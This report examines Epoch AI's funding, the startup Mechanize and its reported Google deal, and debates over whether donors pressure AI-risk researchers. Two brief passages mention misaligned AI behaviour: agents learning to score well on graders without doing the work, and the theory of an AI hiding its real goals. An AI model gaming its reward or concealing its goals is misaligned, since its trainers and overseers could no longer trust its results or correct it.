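OpenAI's contract left Epoch AI free to test any company's models and publish the scores, so there is no evidence here that OpenAI dictated its findings. But OpenAI influenced what Epoch AI told people about its funding, and OpenAI's money helped determine what Epoch AI worked on. Epoch AI had approached several other potential funders first. The contract seems unlikely to explain the staff's doubts about a fast takeoff, because a developer that wants to impress customers benefits more from a test on which its models improve rapidly.

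### Mechanize and its simulated offices

On 17 April 2025, Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett announced Mechanize, a company that would build simulated workplaces, tests and training data to "enable the full automation of the economy". They expected most of AI's value to come from automating ordinary labor rather than from "geniuses in a data center". Erdil and Barnett had argued for that position at Epoch AI weeks earlier.

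The product serves reinforcement learning, a training method that works by trial and error:

1. Mechanize builds a copy of a work computer, with an email inbox, chat channels, a web browser and programming tools.
2. An AI agent gets a task, such as adding a feature to unfamiliar software, and tries to do it.
3. A grading program scores the result.
4. The AI company training the agent uses the score as a reward, so that whatever led to good scores becomes more likely next time.

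Mechanize builds training environments for AI companies rather than training models itself, and has started with software engineering. According to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*, Mechanize considered existing environments too primitive because they lacked internet access, realistic software and other agents to work with. Grading is also difficult, because much office work has no test as clear as checking whether a program runs, and an agent may learn to score well without doing the job.

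Mechanize also tests how long an agent can keep working without help. In May 2026 it introduced a trial that gives an agent 24 hours to write, from scratch, a program that imitates the Game Boy Advance handheld games console. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), compared the company's products to examination halls for coding agents.

The backers came from the technology world and included Friedman, Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed Erdil and Besiroglu on his podcast. Wizcazea's *AI startup Mechanize aims to replace all professional roles*, which relays a New York Times interview, also lists Jeff Dean of Google. None is among the safety-motivated funders discussed so far. Open Philanthropy had helped pay the founders while they worked at Epoch AI, but that is different from investing in the company they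 started after leaving.

### The founders' defense

*A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reported that the announcement brought Besiroglu a lot of online mockery. He defended the company by pointing to explosive economic growth and a paper he had written about it. "Completely automating labor could generate vast abundance," he told TechCrunch (quoted in Slashdot's *Famed AI Researcher Launches Controversial Startup to Replace All Human Workers Everywhere*, 2025). TechCrunch asked whether the wealth would end up with whoever owned the AI agents. His research with Erdil doesn't answer this question, because it estimated how fast output could grow, and an economy can grow tenfold while most people's income falls.

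Besiroglu told The New York Times that the company wanted a fully automated economy "as fast as possible". Wizcazea reports that the founders thought full automation could take 10 to 30 years. That is slower than many forecasts in the industry, but soon enough to affect the careers of most people working today.

In November 2025, the three founders published their fullest reply to those who fear AI. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticizes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The founders could find no standard text that united the AI safety community, so they chose the book as the closest substitute. They objected that it offers little evidence for the claim in its title, and they thought its theory could not be tested.

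Their complaint is strongest against the idea that an AI might hide its real goals. If proponents treat bad behavior as confirmation and good behavior as pretense, nothing that happens before the catastrophe could count against the theory. That is a reason to be suspicious of anyone who becomes more confident in it over time.

But an untestable claim can still be true. Someone who starts with a 10 percent estimate of catastrophe and learns that no available evidence bears on the question should stay at 10 percent. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks by misaligned AI*, written by a reader of the essay, makes a similar point and adds that the founders weren't rejecting safety research but expected it to succeed. Another reader, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues, objected to the demand that only empirical evidence should count.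 The founders' promise of abundance decades from now is also hard to test today.

Yudkowsky and Soares's book is unusually easy to argue against because it claims that catastrophe is nearly certain. A person can reject that claim completely and still put the chance of catastrophe at 5 or 15 percent, as many donors and researchers do. To justify building AI "as fast as possible", Mechanize's founders need a stronger conclusion, either that the danger is very small or that the benefits of speed outweigh it.

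### Google's offer

Mechanize announced on 24 April 2026 that it had raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million, according to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates*. The valuation included the new money, so the investors got about 1.8 percent of the company. A founder's hypothetical 20 percent stake would have been worth $100 million on paper, a year after the founder left a nonprofit.

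In early August, Business Insider reported that Google was in talks with Mechanize about a deal worth more than $1.5 billion, citing four people familiar with the talks (SiliconANGLE, *Google targets AI startup Mechanize’s technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal*, 2026). Mechanize had about 35 employees (Dina, *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up*, 2026), so the reported sum came to about $43 million per employee. Google and Mechanize declined to comment.

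Under the proposed deal, Google would hire some of Mechanize's staff to develop and evaluate models, and take a non-exclusive license to its technology, which Mechanize could still license to others. Many headlines called this an acquisition, but Google was not proposing to buy the company. 凤凰网 reported that Mechanize would continue to exist and own its technology. Google had made similar deals with the startups Character AI and Windsurf. Infobae's *Google negocia un acuerdo de USD 1.500 millones con Mechanize* (2026) explains that companies sometimes choose this structure to avoid the antitrust scrutiny of a full purchase.

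Business Insider reported on 12 September that Google had completed the deal, according to 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile showed that he had joined Google DeepMind in August. The companies have not disclosed the final terms, so the $1.5 billion figure still rests on one news outlet's report, repeated by many others, from before the negotiations had finished.

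Even so, the reported deal was worth about 31 times the roughly $47.8 million that Coefficient Giving has given Epoch AI since 2022. If money decides what researchers believe, industry has far more of it to influence them with than the donors do. That is a problem for Andreessen's claim that AI risk researchers are "paid to be doomers", at least for those whose skills AI companies want, because many of them could earn more elsewhere. This objection is weaker for researchers whose only likely employers are groups that study AI danger.

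### Which came first, the views or the company?

A founder with shares in an automation company has an obvious reason to think automation is safe. The founders' statements can be compared with the date on which they announced the company:

| Date | Who | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Erdil and Besiroglu | Full automation could bring explosive growth, and there is too little evidence to assume that an AI with bad goals would hide them |
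| 2023 | Erdil | A median of 40 years until AI can do nearly all remote work |
| 2024 | Barnett | Less than a 20 percent chance of doom this century, and the main theories of doom seem unfalsifiable |
| March 2025 | Erdil and Barnett | Most of AI's value will come from ordinary work |
| 17 April 2025 | All three | Announcement of Mechanize |
| April 2025 | Erdil | A median of about 20 years, and a 10 percent chance of a rapid software-driven speedup within a decade |
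| November 2025 | All three | The essay against the Yudkowsky and Soares book |

Barnett's case is the clearest. About a year before the company appeared, he complained that people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organization, rarely predicted anything that would happen before the disaster. The November essay repeats the complaint. His estimate of just under 20 percent was not especially low, though. It would have been well within the range of the Open Philanthropy contest judges' estimates, although they were answering a slightly different question.

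Erdil's doubts about a sudden takeoff also predated the company. His forecasts don't look like a sales pitch either, because investors in automation would presumably prefer to hear that it's less than 20 years away. There is less evidence of Besiroglu's skepticism from before the founding. He had co-written the 2023 review, but the clearest attack on arguments for doom under his name came seven months after the founding, when he had a company to defend.

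The March 2025 article is weak evidence about whether the views or the commercial interest came first. It appeared about four weeks before the announcement, and the founders had almost certainly thought about the company before then, since they had to plan it, find investors and leave their jobs. Wizcazea dates the company's beginnings to 2024, which conflicts with the rest of the coverage and is probably a mistake, but outsiders don't know when the three men started to discuss the idea. Only the statements from 2023, and probably Barnett's from 2024, clearly predate the commercial interest.

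### Three explanations and the people who stayed

The founders may have started Mechanize because of their beliefs, or the prospect of profit may have shaped those beliefs. A third possibility is that optimists are leaving grant-funded research for industry while worried researchers stay. Each explanation implies something different about the people who remain at Epoch AI.

| Explanation | The founders | The colleagues who remain |
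|---|---|---|
| Belief led to the company | Held their views before the company and would keep them if it failed | Include some people who are just as optimistic but prefer research |
| Profit shaped belief | Became more reassuring once they had shares | Stay closer to the views the founders used to hold |
| Optimists leave for industry | Need not have changed their minds | Become more worried on average, though no individual does |

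The dates suggest that Barnett and Erdil's views came from sincere belief rather than profit, but profit may still have influenced all three founders. A person can start a company because of a sincere opinion and then find that opinion much harder to give up, since changing his mind would now mean losing his job, his shares and the respect of his employees. Google wanted better coding models and had no obvious reason to care whether the founders wrote essays about Yudkowsky. The essay may have helped with recruitment, but the coding products alone can explain Google's interest.

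An outsider could test whether profit influenced the founders' views by comparing them with colleagues who held similar views in 2023 and stayed at the nonprofit. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, nearly fits that description. He also moved toward skepticism, which shows that a researcher could reach such a position without leaving for a startup. The comparison is imperfect because Epoch AI itself has investments and clients in the AI industry.

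Sevilla's decision to stay also counts against the strongest version of the idea that optimists leave. So does the work of Anson Ho, who was still at Epoch AI later in 2025 when he and Parker Whitfill also cast doubt on a software-only explosion. But three of the organization's most prolific advocates of gradual progress left at the same time, and two of them had written much of its case for that view. If their replacements are more worried, Epoch AI's average view will shift.

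Researchers who are worried about AI also take jobs at AI companies, as Daniel Kokotajlo did at OpenAI, and some of them hope to make the systems safer. A study of three founders therefore can't establish that optimists in general leave while pessimists stay. Testing that would require the stated views of everyone who joined or left groups like Epoch AI over several years, recorded before they moved, including those who went to AI companies because they were worried.

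## What happened after the disagreement: criticism, later grants and self-censorship

Much of the public mocked Mechanize for wanting to replace human workers. People worried about AI safety complained instead that three researchers had built their careers on money meant to make AI safer and were now using what they had learned to speed AI up. Some concluded that groups like Epoch AI should hire people who share their donors' values, or return unspent money. Epoch AI's largest donor doesn't seem to have reached that conclusion, because it has given the group far more since 2025 than it had before.

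### The charge of betrayal

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, wrote that he had "huge respect" for the founders' work at Epoch AI but was sad to see the new company. The day after the announcement, one effective altruist warned of another Anthropic, meaning a company that had founders with ties to the movement but ended up making AI more powerful. He asked the founders for a written case that their plan was safe and for a public debate. Others doubted that more debate would help, since one of the founders, Matthew Barnett, had been arguing with AI safety researchers for years.

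Barnett said that a prominent effective altruist had publicly called him a "sellout and traitor" simply because he had co-founded an AI startup. A critic disputed that explanation, saying that Barnett had taken money for AI safety and was allegedly using the results to do the opposite of what the donors wanted. The critic first described the donors as people who wanted to slow AI down. After another commenter objected, he changed this to people who wanted to study trends in AI to make it safer.

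Barnett answered that he had never taken money earmarked for slowing AI and spent it on speeding AI up. He said Mechanize was a new company with its own investors and had no plans to make meaningful use of the benchmarks, datasets or tools he had worked on before. As far as he knew, the grant that paid his salary had no condition about slowing AI. He also thought it absurd that a past donor to his employer should have a permanent claim on his opinions or his choice of work.

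Barnett's critics noticed the word "meaningful", which left room for some use of the earlier work. When one of them pressed him on it, he said people were treating an accusation as credible without any evidence, and compared this to cult behavior. He later conceded that the comparison had probably made the argument worse.

Nobody in these exchanges produced evidence that Mechanize had taken anything from Epoch AI. One commenter cited a tweet claiming that the founders had worked on closely related things while still employed there, but he thought it was too strong to say that they had definitely built Mechanize then. He withdrew an earlier remark implying that Open Philanthropy had knowingly funded the startup, but still thought its money had probably supported early work on Mechanize through the founders' salaries. That is possible, but people very commonly plan a new job while still in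 the old one, and doing so doesn't amount to diverting a grant.

### What Epoch AI had promised its donors

A donor can complain of betrayal only if the recipient promised something. In 2022, Epoch's founders wrote in *Announcing Epoch* that they wanted to clarify when and how people would develop transformative AI. That committed them to investigating the question without promising a particular answer. Open Philanthropy similarly described its first grant as support for a group that studies trends in machine learning and forecasts transformative AI. In February 2023 it added $188,558 for "worldview investigations", which suggests that it did not consider Epoch's conclusions settled.

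These public descriptions are only a few sentences long, so the grant agreements could contain conditions they don't mention. The descriptions do support Barnett's claim that nobody had openly asked Epoch AI to slow AI down.

The critics' better argument was that Epoch AI let people assume it was part of the AI safety community. It had asked for donations on a website for effective altruists in early 2023 and was still recruiting there in December 2024. Its founding announcement described close collaboration with Open Philanthropy and listed one of the funder's analysts, Tom Davidson, as an adviser. Many readers reasonably made that assumption. Even Dyos, writing for a general audience, called it an AI governance institution.

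Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) appeared seven weeks after the Mechanize announcement. In it the director, Jaime Sevilla, said people often asked him that question. He answered that Epoch AI exists to improve society's understanding of where AI is heading, and that it was not an AI developer, a policy think tank or an incubator for companies. The statement would have been more useful three years earlier, before donors and job applicants had formed their own impressions.

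One commenter compared the founders to a lawyer who trains at an environmental charity and then takes a lucrative job with a timber company. Many people would think less of her even if she broke no promise. But Epoch AI's researchers had been hired to measure things, not to take a side as the lawyer was. A closer comparison would be a forester who counted trees, published the counts and then joined the timber company. Environmentalists might dislike her choice, but they could still use her counts.

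Donors did get data they could use. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote *Situational Awareness* and expects much faster progress than Sevilla does, gave Epoch AI $200,000 for a pilot benchmark in January 2025. In its 2025 impact report, Epoch AI (2026) quotes Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, saying he plans to use its capabilities index in a new model of takeoff. Epoch AI chose which testimonials to print, but Lifland's is informative because he disagrees with its director about the danger.

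### Refunds, hiring and trust

In February 2023, Epoch AI was trying to raise enough money to last until September 2025. A commenter pointed out that it could have spent donations long after its leaders changed their minds. He thought it might have a duty to return the unspent money or pass it on to another group if the donors would have refused to give had they known. He argued that a progressive campaign group that turns moderate, for example, shouldn't use progressives' donations to promote its new position. He recognized that any shift at Epoch AI was smaller, and that the donors had arguably received the forecasts and information they paid for. Someone else asked whether 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, should also repay its donors after deciding to concentrate on AI.

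A refund rule makes sense for campaigners but would do a lot of harm in research. Suppose a group has $3 million in the bank and comes to think the danger is smaller than it had believed. If it has to return the money once it says so, it would lose $3 million and perhaps everyone's job. That would give it a strong incentive to censor itself, even though the donors never asked it to.

Hiring for shared values would have a similar effect by changing who does the research. If Epoch AI had screened applicants strictly enough to exclude Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, it would also have lost much of its published case for gradual progress. One commenter replied to the proposal that the responsibility lay instead with funders, who should look at the whole organization before funding it and not assume that people who work on a topic near AI safety are worried about AI.

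The most persuasive criticism of the founders came from someone who wanted skeptics in these organizations. He said forecasting groups need people with different views to correct one another's biases, and colleagues have to be able to share what they know. He argued that if skeptics use that knowledge to profit from faster AI, which he called burning the commons, people will stop trusting them and funders will find it harder to support the next group with mixed opinions.

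He may well be right about the effect on trust, whether or not the founders did anything wrong. But some remedies don't involve screening anyone's opinions. Governments often make officials wait before they take certain private jobs, for instance, and a research group could restrict what departing staff do with confidential data. Such rules would apply equally to an optimist who starts an automation company and a pessimist who joins Anthropic.

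### The grants before and after

The donors' own behavior is better evidence of what dissent costs than anything their supporters wrote online. Epoch AI lists nine grants from Coefficient Giving, including those it made as Open Philanthropy:

| Month given by Epoch AI | Amount | Purpose | Compared with the Mechanize announcement (17 April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support | Before |
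| February 2023 | $188,558 | Worldview investigations | Before |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support | Before |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support | Before |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | FrontierMath improvements | Before |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support | Same month |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public data center tracker | After |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing budget | After |
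| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support | After |

Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* dates one of these grants to February 2025 instead of April 2024. It describes a two-year award of the same amount, $4,132,488, and says that the award followed the April 2023 support, with no mention of another grant in between. Since two separate grants are unlikely to match to the dollar, this is almost certainly one grant with two dates, and it should be counted once in any total.

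Epoch AI's accounts fit this reading. Epoch AI reports raising $10.3 million from donors and collaborators in 2025, which is less than the $8.5 million and the $4.13 million combined, so the total can't include both.

The most likely explanation for the gap is that Epoch AI recorded the month the funder agreed to the grant, while Good Ventures recorded the month it completed the award. An older Epoch AI list already gave the date as April 2024. That list linked to details of every earlier grant but not this one, possibly because the funder had not yet published it. Epoch AI also separated from its fiscal sponsor, the charity that handled its money, in early 2025. Moving the grant to a new legal entity might have required new paperwork.

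By February 2025, Barnett had published his doubts about the main theories of doom, and Epoch AI had just apologized for keeping OpenAI's role in FrontierMath quiet. If Open Philanthropy was still free to refuse at that point, it paid despite both, but if it had committed itself ten months earlier, in April 2024, the payment is much weaker evidence of its tolerance.

The timing of the $8.5 million grant is less clear, because Epoch AI gives only the month, April 2025, and Mechanize was announced in the middle of it. Open Philanthropy probably made its decision before the announcement, since a funder would rarely assess and approve so large a grant in the 13 days left in April. But it may already have known that the founders were leaving. Epoch AI and Open Philanthropy also date the previous grant ten months apart, so the month on Epoch AI's list may not be the month of the decision. The grant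 therefore can't be used as evidence that Open Philanthropy reacted either well or badly to Mechanize.

The three grants made in 2026 certainly came after the disagreement. They total $26.1 million, almost twice the $13.3 million that Epoch AI lists from the same funder through March 2025. Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is not on the list before 2026, gave $195,000 in May of that year and $451,000 in October.

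It is less clear how generous the October grant is, because Epoch AI doesn't say how many years it covers. Epoch AI spent $5 million in 2025, 70 percent more than the year before. If spending stayed at that level, the $22.7 million would last about four and a half years. If spending kept growing by 70 percent a year, the money would last about 16 months from the start of 2027.

AI Impacts is a poorer test. Katja Grace was still publishing there in 2024, two years after her essay listing objections, so the essay didn't end the organization. But the group may have survived on other donors' money, or on less than it asked for. To tell what happened, an outsider would need the dates and amounts of each donor's grants before and after the essay appeared in August 2022. Even a generous renewal would be little evidence that donors tolerate skeptics, because Grace remained worried about AI and soon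 argued for slowing it down.

### What the renewal shows

Epoch AI had published much of the case against a sudden takeoff. Its director had said publicly that he had become more skeptical of AI risk and supported faster development. Three of its best-known researchers had left to work on automating the economy, and Epoch AI had reposted their announcement and wished them luck. It still kept its main donor. A funder that punished disagreement would have had plenty of reasons to stop, and Epoch AI would have struggled to replace the money quickly, since the $8.5 million alone equaled more than four fifths of what it raised in 2025.

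The renewal is weaker evidence about the most skeptical researchers, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, because they had already left. Coefficient Giving did not have to decide in 2026 whether to pay them for another three years. A suspicious reader could argue that it gave more because they were gone.

The jump in funding has more ordinary explanations, though. AI had become a much bigger subject, and Epoch AI was growing fast, with 21 full-time staff by the end of 2025. A funder that wanted to be rid of skeptics would also presumably have objected to Sevilla, a skeptic who was still the director in January 2026, two months before the first of the later grants.

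Coefficient Giving may simply want the data, whatever its authors believe. Luke Muehlhauser, who manages Coefficient Giving's work on AI governance and policy, says in Epoch AI's report that the funder's grantmaking strategy depends heavily on how soon advanced AI will arrive. He adds that the funder has often used numbers from Epoch AI's reports to analyze that question. Two of the three grants in 2026 fit this explanation, since they paid for a data center tracker and computing power, but the largest was general support, which Epoch AI can also spend on essays the funder dislikes.

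A funder's outlook can reach an organization through people as well as grants. After leaving its fiscal sponsor, Epoch AI acquired its own board, whose members in January 2026 were Sevilla, Maria de la Lama, Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson. Cotra and Davidson had both worked at Open Philanthropy, and Davidson is a leading defender of the software-only intelligence explosion that Epoch AI's staff had doubted. A board can normally dismiss an organization's director. There is no sign that this board has interfered with research, and Cotra and Davidson know the subject unusually well. But readers who want to know whether Epoch AI stays open to skeptics can look at who joins its board and staff as well as who funds it.

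### Warnings about losing money

The best-known testimony about fear of these funders predates Mechanize and concerns the study of existential risk in general. In December 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, researchers in the field at Oxford and Cambridge, released a paper called *Democratising Risk*. They argued that the field relied too heavily on the moral and technological views of a small, unrepresentative group.

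Cremer and Kemp said in a post accompanying the paper that some colleagues had tried to stop them from publishing, largely for fear of offending funders. Senior scholars had told them privately that people who criticized central figures in effective altruism might be unable to get grants from the movement's donors, including Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp said they didn't know whether the fear was justified.

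Nick Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, who both had influence over a great deal of that money, replied in public. Beckstead, who announced the Future Fund's prizes for changing its mind the following year, wrote that the paper would not count against its authors or their institutions in any funding decision he made. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, agreed. He said he was glad the authors had published it and that whoever had warned them did not speak for Open Philanthropy.

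Both sides could be telling the truth. The warnings came from colleagues, not from funders, and a researcher who believes such a warning will hold back criticism even if the warning is false. The replies probably reassured some people, but they addressed only deliberate retaliation. A funder with no grudge can still find a critic's next proposal unconvincing because it starts from assumptions the funder rejects.

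Cremer and Kemp did publish their paper, so it was not successfully suppressed. But their testimony suggests that others heard similar advice and took it, though the number is unknown.

In January 2023 a group of effective altruists gave similar testimony in *Doing EA Better*, a long, anonymous critique of the movement. They said they withheld their names because speaking up could harm their careers and their chances of getting grants, and that many people who agreed with them kept quiet for the same reason. Outsiders can't check an anonymous group's prospects, and people may overestimate how much trouble their opinions would cause them. Still, researchers who are afraid to sign their names will rarely leave better evidence of self-censorship.

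The pressure on people who doubt the danger from AI seems to come as much from peers as from donors. Grace trusted her own estimate of the risk less because she felt social pressure to hold certain beliefs. Some effective altruists were disappointed when Sevilla wrote that he wanted faster AI partly so that his older relatives could benefit. He complained that they expected him to pretend that he didn't put the people closest to him first. In a later argument about his motives, one participant proposed assuming that nobody is motivated by reducing existential risk unless they say so directly.

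Sevilla said what he thought anyway and kept both his job and his donor. A junior researcher with one year left on a contract might still conclude from the same events, or from what happened to Barnett, that speaking openly is risky. A person can also lose friends, collaborators and invitations without losing a grant, and those losses would not appear in a list of donations.

### The cases nobody can count

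Everyone discussed so far had a job, published something and attracted attention. Researchers whose applications failed, or who never wrote the paper they had in mind, are much harder to find. Funders rarely disclose which applications they reject.

A published list of grants can hide a lot. For example, two hypothetical funders might each list 35 grants, 30 to researchers worried about AI catastrophe and five to skeptics.

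| | Worried applicants | Funded | Skeptical applicants | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funder A | 60 | 30 | 40 | 5 |
| Funder B | 60 | 30 | 10 | 5 |

Funder A accepts half of the worried applicants but only one in eight skeptics, while Funder B accepts half of each group. Their published lists are identical, so an outsider who sees only the lists can't tell which funder is biased.

Even the full table might not clear Funder B of selecting against skeptics. Perhaps only 10 skeptics were interested in the work, or perhaps 40 were and 30 didn't apply because they had heard that skeptics never get funded. In the second case, the funder's reputation would have deterred most of the interested skeptics, but its records of refusals would still look fair.

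Unwritten papers are even harder to assess, because one person often makes the decision privately. A researcher who drops a project for fear of upsetting a donor may also have found the data poor and the topic dull, and may not know which reason decided it. It would be misleading to count every abandoned idea as censorship or to ignore them all.

A funder could help measure some of this by giving an outside researcher all its grant applications, including rejected ones, while keeping applicants' names private. Raters who didn't know the outcomes could then score each proposal for quality and for how skeptical its author seemed. If skeptical proposals were rejected more often than equally good proposals that expressed worry about AI catastrophe, that would be evidence of selection against skeptics. The funder should not choose the raters, because they would have biases of their own.

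A funder could learn even more by choosing at random among the proposals it finds hardest to decide between. The winners and losers would then be similar on average, so if the winners later published more alarming work, the money would be the likely cause. This needs a fairly large number of applicants, and someone has to track the losers' work.

For self-censorship, survey researchers have a method that protects people who admit something embarrassing. Each researcher privately flips a coin. On heads she answers yes regardless, and on tails she says truthfully whether she has ever withheld or softened a skeptical conclusion for fear of losing money or standing. A yes reveals little about any one person, since it may just mean heads. But if *p* is the true share who have done it, the expected share of yes answers is

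0.5 + 0.5 × p.

If 60 percent answer yes, *p* is about 20 percent. Protecting respondents this way makes the estimate less precise. With 200 answers, the 95 percent interval would run from about 6 to 34 percent, and a field this small might not provide many more answers. The same survey should also ask about withheld alarming conclusions, because researchers who hope for a job at an AI company may have reasons to soften those.

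The easiest improvement would be better dates. For each grant, a funder could publish the date of its decision, the period covered, any conditions, and whether the recipient had asked for more. This would settle whether Open Philanthropy approved the $8.5 million before or after it knew about Mechanize.
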